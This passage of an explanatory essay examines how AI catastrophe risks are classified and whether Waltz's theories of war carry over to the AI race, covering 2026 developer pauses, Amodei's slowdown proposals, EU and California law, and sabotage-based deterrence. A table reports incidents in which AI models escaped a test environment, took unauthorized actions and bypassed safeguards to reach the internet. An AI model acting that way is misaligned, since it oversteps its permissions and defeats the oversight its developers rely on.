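### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

AI researchers have argued about whether to sort risks this way. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected to dividing existential risks (x-risks), which threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, into accidents and misuse. He thought that calling such a disaster an accident would absolve developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse would suggest that someone malicious had wanted it. He argued that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in exchange for a large personal benefit, and neither word describes that behavior well.

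Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when a product fails, "accident" sounds to him more like an accusation. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounds to him as though no particular person or company did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

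Usage of "accident" is too mixed to settle what the word implies. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's poor safety culture as a "Highway Accident Report", which supports Shah's view. But Olivier Coutu, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Krueger's worry about incentives is more important and would remain even if everyone said "unintended harm" instead.

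Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, wanted to keep a way to distinguish disasters that an AI system's operators wanted from those they didn't. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming he means the first kind, however often he explains that he means the second. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. He gave the example of two countries at war that each tell a very powerful AI system to win. Both systems do as they are told, and all of humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's behavior misuse, and neither system did anything its operators hadn't wanted. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say anyone had intended the result, since people's intentions never specify everything they care about.

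Krueger also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as an introduction. But they argue there that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural, because one can take a structural view of any risk. They would rather ask how important incentives are to a particular risk, or how much changing those incentives would reduce it.

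If a disaster requires both bad incentives and a careless developer, one person can correctly say that all of the risk is structural and another that all of it is accidental. The shares of risk assigned to different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%. Krueger's claim makes more sense if it means that better incentives would have prevented most of the disasters he can imagine.

Clarke and Whittlestone's own example was the Uber crash. They said it had structural causes but was also an accident, since the engineers had shown some incompetence. A reader objected that the engineers must have realized they were making the car less safe. Clarke agreed that the crash was not simply an accident, and by then he thought the categories mostly caused confusion. He cared more about the point that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of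 all three. His view is close to the one in Waltz's last chapter, although malice and incompetence both belong to Waltz's first image.

The same discussion produced a finer scale, borrowed from law, that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could be expected to foresee. Lawyers grade the conduct of each person or company separately, so one crash can involve several grades. Uber had already caught 18 drivers with their phones, so it could hardly claim that another case was unforeseeable, though a court might grade the driver's own conduct differently.

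### Following the path to a catastrophe

A researcher can also describe how a harm unfolds instead of choosing a label for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

Chin first described each risk along seven dimensions:

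- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- whether people, AI systems or both are responsible
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causes follow one another in a line or interact in more complicated ways, such as feedback loops
- whether the harm spreads to outsiders
- whether it is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of some earlier effect

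The choice between accident and misuse is only the first of these seven.

Chin then traced one possible path for each risk, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the biological example, a developer releases an AI tool for designing organisms, and a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a dangerous one. At the start of this path, the developer could make the tool less capable, and at the end, other people could limit the pandemic. Someone who classified the case simply as misuse might think only about stopping the malicious person.

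For geopolitical conflict, the hazard is a tense relationship between countries racing to develop AI. Chin wrote that practically any event could then set off a war. The hazard closely resembles what Waltz called a permissive cause. The example also shows that a path doesn't have to depend on one predictable trigger.

The method suits the Uber crash well because so many people could have prevented it. Uber later put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second pause, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. When Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and didn't hit the pedestrian. Uber ran this test itself, on a case it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a new situation.

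Chin's six risks are still categories. Chin works out only one path for each and assigns no probabilities, so readers can't use the results to compare the risks or to tell which step is most worth blocking. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Chin associates structural risk with complicated interactions among causes and classifies environmental harm from data centers as linear, but Krueger, like Clarke and Whittlestone, uses climate change as a standard example of structural harm. They are thinking of incentives, which can do great damage even when each step leads simply to the next.

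A path can also begin too late. Chin usually starts with what an AI system can do, which may leave out the pressures that led a company to build it. Uber's path would likewise leave out competition if it began when the car left the garage.

### When a single label is enough

Separating risks into groups is useful when the groups call for different responses. If the driver in Tempe had hit the pedestrian on purpose, the injuries might have been the same, but a murderer could look for a way around each new safeguard, and a distracted driver has no reason to. One of Krueger's readers argued similarly that better safety procedures can keep actors from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while school shootings call for laws and security, and wars call for better relations between countries. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns. He allowed that the distinction might be useful in a few contexts,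 but couldn't recall reading a use of it that he thought did more good than harm.

Labels are also useful for keeping records. If a regulator uses the same rule each year to assign every incident to one group, it can notice when deliberate attacks become more common. The groups' percentages add up to 100 because each incident counts only once, but they don't show how much each cause contributed. In the invented example, a regulator would record all ten deaths as accidents, but a law requiring every company to install a reliable backup brake would prevent all ten, even if the drivers went on watching television.

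## Do Waltz's arguments about remedies carry over to AI?

A backup brake works even if the driver isn't paying attention, because the driver isn't trying to defeat it. But competing governments and companies react to one another's precautions and sometimes exploit them. Waltz thought most plans for peace overlooked this, and in his last chapter he explained why he expected them to fail.

### Three cures and two warnings

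Each image suggests its own cure for war: better people, better states or a world government. Waltz thought that anyone who proposes a single cure has to show both how the necessary changes could come about and that they would be enough. He noticed that people who focus on one cause of war often swing between hope and despair, because change in that area comes slowly and accomplishes less than they expected.

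Waltz warned reformers about two mistakes. The first is removing only one cause of war when several are at work. If wars occur both because people are irrational and because states are badly organized, reforming only the states may do little good. The second is forgetting that a remedy for one cause can make matters worse if it neglects the others. Waltz's example was the 1930s, when Hitler became more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace.

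That sequence doesn't prove that the democracies encouraged Hitler, who had long wanted to expand eastward, but their restraint made his early moves less risky. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, in breach of two treaties, France did not send its army to expel them. Waltz thought that no policy, including firmness, is good for peace in itself, because its effects depend on what other states do. If one major country became pacifist, that might help bring peace or might hasten the next war.

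A developer deciding whether to slow down has a similar problem. Suppose two developers are racing and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If one slows down and the other follows, the risk falls to 5 percent. If the other rushes ahead with fewer precautions, it rises to 30 percent. With these invented numbers, slowing down lowers the risk on average only if the rival is more than 40 percent likely to follow. The warning therefore does not rule out restraint, provided the developer has some idea of how its rival will respond.

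### A life worse than death

Waltz agreed that if anarchy causes war, as the third image holds, then world government is the logical remedy, but he thought it was unattainable in practice. Robert Hutchins, a former head of the University of Chicago, had argued that world government was necessary and therefore possible. Waltz replied that showing the need for an institution doesn't bring it into existence. He also thought that the more people differ, the more force it takes to hold them together, and a world government would have to hold everyone together. He wrote that people might die in the attempt to unite, or end up "uniting and living a life worse than death".

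Governments had already failed to agree on a more modest remedy, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. An authority with power over every large AI project would raise the same question of who gives up an advantage first.

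Waltz's argument against world government carries over less easily, because it rests partly on his belief that people could survive without one. Someone who expects an uncontrolled AI race to kill everyone won't accept that premise, and may consider even a harsh world government the smaller risk. But AI would also give such a government better tools for watching its subjects, which might increase the danger of a life worse than death.

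### A promise to stop

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals Rather Than Delay* reports. Under the new policy, it would delay a dangerous model only while it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace, which is very close to Waltz's second warning.

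The new condition also limits how long a pause can last. If a company with a two-month lead stops work while its rivals keep going, its lead will be gone after two months, and it could then start again even if the safety problem remained. Anthropic would also have to judge for itself how large its lead was.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who had called the race suicidal, blamed the companies for their own predicament. According to Atlas Daily, he told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is a good reply about American competitors, since one government could bind them all, but a weaker one about Chinese competitors, whom an American law would not reach.

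### Four pauses in 2026

Within months, Anthropic and its main rival had each paused some of their work anyway.

| When | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some advanced training, for two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions |
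| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | A model had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment, and said no incident was involved |

The close timing of the August pauses is poor evidence that one developer's restraint leads another to follow, because OpenAI and Anthropic were each responding to incidents with their own models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described OpenAI's pause as a shift of resources toward safety. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had become the second leading developer to disclose a pause.

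Anthropic's November delay of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, is a better test because no accident forced it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead that size over China.

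#### Did rivals take advantage?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that caution has set them back. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its September pause hurt it competitively. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Neither company was in obvious danger of falling far behind, though. In mid-September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race it wanted to slow down.

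Google apparently did not slow its releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, though the site is a weak source for this. Google probably began training those models before the latest pauses, so even an accurate count wouldn't show that it sped up in response. Releases are also a poor measure of restraint. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, while training of their successor was on hold.

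Outsiders also can't easily check how much a company has slowed down. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued, which will make up for part of the delay, and that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work. The best evidence that the delay was real comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, where the company warned investors in October that it had recently delayed pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful of the pause, accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law thus made the company's claim more believable, but no court can do the same for a promise between rival governments.

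These cases show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks and remain among the leaders. They can't settle whether Waltz's second warning applies to AI, because a rival has little time to exploit a two-week pause and may not know about it until it's over. A year-long pause would be a much harder test.

### What Amodei's call produced

In September, between the August pauses and OpenAI's second pause, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems were beginning to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers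 from them. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps. Developers would give independent evaluators employee-level access inside their companies, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same. This is the clearest case of one rival matching another's restraint, but letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

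Altman may have needed little persuading. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report, published the day before Amodei's essay, that Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold what they developed from the public. Withholding the newest models would protect people from their misuse but do little about accidents inside the laboratories, where several of the year's incidents began.

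Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. That suspicion had some basis, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to make sure that a slowdown didn't let China overtake the United States. To Beijing, this could look much like his earlier plan for a democratic lead.

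#### How a waiting period would work

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to put the slowdown into effect. He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems. Anthropic first adopted its own rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety research may go ahead. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

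A required wait between generations of AI models matters most when progress is very fast. Suppose the first new generation takes 120 days to build, and each generation helps build the next in half the time. Ten generations would then take only about 240 days. If developers had to wait between generations, they would soon spend more time waiting than building.

| Wait between generations | Time needed for ten generations |
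|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| 14 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days |

In practice, waits would delay progress less than this, because people and older models could keep working. Developers might also disagree about which research counts as safety work. Still, the example shows why Amodei compares the rule to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which limit a chain reaction without stopping it.

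Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

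Waltz would probably have asked whether Beijing would see the pause as a sign of good faith or as a chance to catch up. Lifland's plan allows for both possibilities, so it is less vulnerable to Waltz's second warning than an unconditional promise to stay paused. But it depends on noticing in time if Beijing has kept racing.

### Who can make a developer stop?

Within a country or a union of countries, a law is the obvious remedy for a race. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

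California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is much weaker. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for a violation, but the law gives nobody the power to forbid a release. For a company with annual revenue of 50 billion dollars, the maximum European fine would be 1.5 billion dollars, which is 1,500 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

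Both laws are enforceable, unlike a promise. A developer that wants to cut corners has to consider what it might lose, and its more careful competitors can expect the same rules to apply to everyone in the market. But Europe's power is mainly over access to its market. An American company could train a model in Texas and use it only for its own research without offering it to Europeans, and the EU's law exempts systems used only for military purposes. Amodei's proposal tries to close part of this gap. UA.News reports that he wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or sell it.

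American law may even hinder a slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that an agreement among competitors to slow down could count as a cartel, and reports that OpenAI asked lawmakers whether it would be legal. Governments in anarchy can sign any treaty but have nobody to enforce it, whereas companies have a government that could enforce their agreement but might punish them for making it. The remedy for companies is a change in the law, which Amodei acknowledged when he wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

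It is unclear whether Congress will provide it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that states have led the way so far, and that politicians in Washington are debating whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

#### Who watches the regulator?

Waltz feared that a world government might be worse than the wars it was meant to prevent. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, has a similar worry about domestic AI regulation. Freedom Bunker quotes him complaining that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold power over it. He also expects large developers to shape the rules to keep out newcomers. Karpf has the opposite worry, that companies might be left to police themselves,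 and he trusts Amodei with that power even less than Le Pogam trusts the state.

They are each right about a danger, but a national regulator is much easier to restrain than a world government. Courts can overrule it, voters can replace the politicians who appointed it, and people who dislike its rules can move abroad. AI developers can move too, which limits the regulator's power over AI.

### Agreements without enforcement

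On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei credited it with recommending steps similar to the evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it, so it resembles the court Bentham imagined, which could publish its rulings but not impose them. No one could have given that court an army to enforce its rulings, but the American government could ask Congress for a binding law at any time.

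OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before building systems above the next threshold. The proposal has the same weakness as the accord, since UA.News reports that OpenAI didn't specify a role for government or a penalty for violators. It also needs a common measure of how capable a model is, because rivals would find it hard to keep to a limit if they couldn't agree on when someone had passed it. OpenAI suggested a score for how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently.

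In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could prevent some conflicts by correcting false suspicions, even though neither it nor the dialogue can punish anyone.

Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington would call to report 80 percent of accidents, but would also falsely report 20 percent of attacks as accidents, then a call reporting an accident lowers Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack from 50 to 20 percent. If Washington would be equally likely to make that call in either case, Beijing learns nothing from it. Such calls are therefore more useful if each side can check some of what the other tells it. Evaluators inside the AI companies might eventually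 help with this checking, though a government is unlikely to let its rival choose them.

### Giving rivals something to lose

Incentives can also change while everyone remains free to do as they please. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better employees and customers, so their competitors imitate them. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

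A race to the top could work for practices that are easy to adopt or popular, but it's less promising for long delays. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down unsettled some of their customers. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the race to the top is also a race to superintelligence.

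#### Why Waltz came to trust nuclear weapons

Governments have more drastic ways to change each other's incentives, such as building frightening weapons, but in 1959 Waltz doubted that such weapons would bring lasting peace. People had predicted that dynamite and the balloon would end war, and he suspected that someone had once said the same about the spear. He thought fear might produce a temporary truce. But a state that briefly gained a decisive advantage might attack to escape its fear, and great powers too frightened to fight a large war might fight several small ones.

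By 1981, when he published *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz was much more hopeful. He argued that leaders go to war with ordinary weapons because they think they can win with bearable losses, and that the threat of nuclear retaliation makes this very hard to believe. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of seizing territory worth 100 in a war that causes it losses of 20. Attacking is worth 60 − 20 = 40. If there is also a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, which would cause losses of 10,000, the value of attacking falls by 100, to −60. The attacker can therefore decide not to attack even if it thinks retaliation is unlikely and doesn't calculate very carefully.

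This remedy doesn't require better people, better states or a world government. In 1988, Waltz described the United States and the Soviet Union as countries known for impulsive behavior that had become cautious and forbearing when it mattered most. He credited this partly to nuclear weapons and partly to there being only two great powers.

Waltz may have changed his mind partly because nuclear weapons became harder to destroy. The first American submarine with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960, a year after *Man, the State, and War* appeared. Once both sides could strike back after a surprise attack, neither could expect a first strike to remove the threat it feared. His worry about smaller wars has held up better. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year, though they kept the fighting limited.

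#### Can states deter a bid for AI dominance?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move to cyberattacks against power plants or cooling systems, and bomb data centers as a last resort. A government that expects this has less reason to try for dominance. To keep the threat from leading to a wider war, *Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centers away from cities.

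Soon after the proposal appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, with good reason. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can wait because its submarines will survive. A country that fears a rival's AI has to act before the rival dominates it, which makes sabotage resemble a preventive war.

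A bid for AI dominance could look like any other large computing project, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has called this an observability problem. Suppose that 10 of 200 large training runs are bids for dominance, and that spies flag 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. They would flag 9 real bids and 19 ordinary projects. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three, and those it wrongly attacked might retaliate.

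Sabotage might also fail. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying one data center may delay a project without ending it. And a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its projects and finish them quickly, which would leave less time for safety.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended deterrence as the best option. They can fairly point out that governments already spy on and sabotage each other's weapons programs, so an AI project that frightened its rivals might be attacked whether or not anyone adopted the strategy. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It slowed Iran's nuclear program for a time, but Iran went on to install more centrifuges than before.
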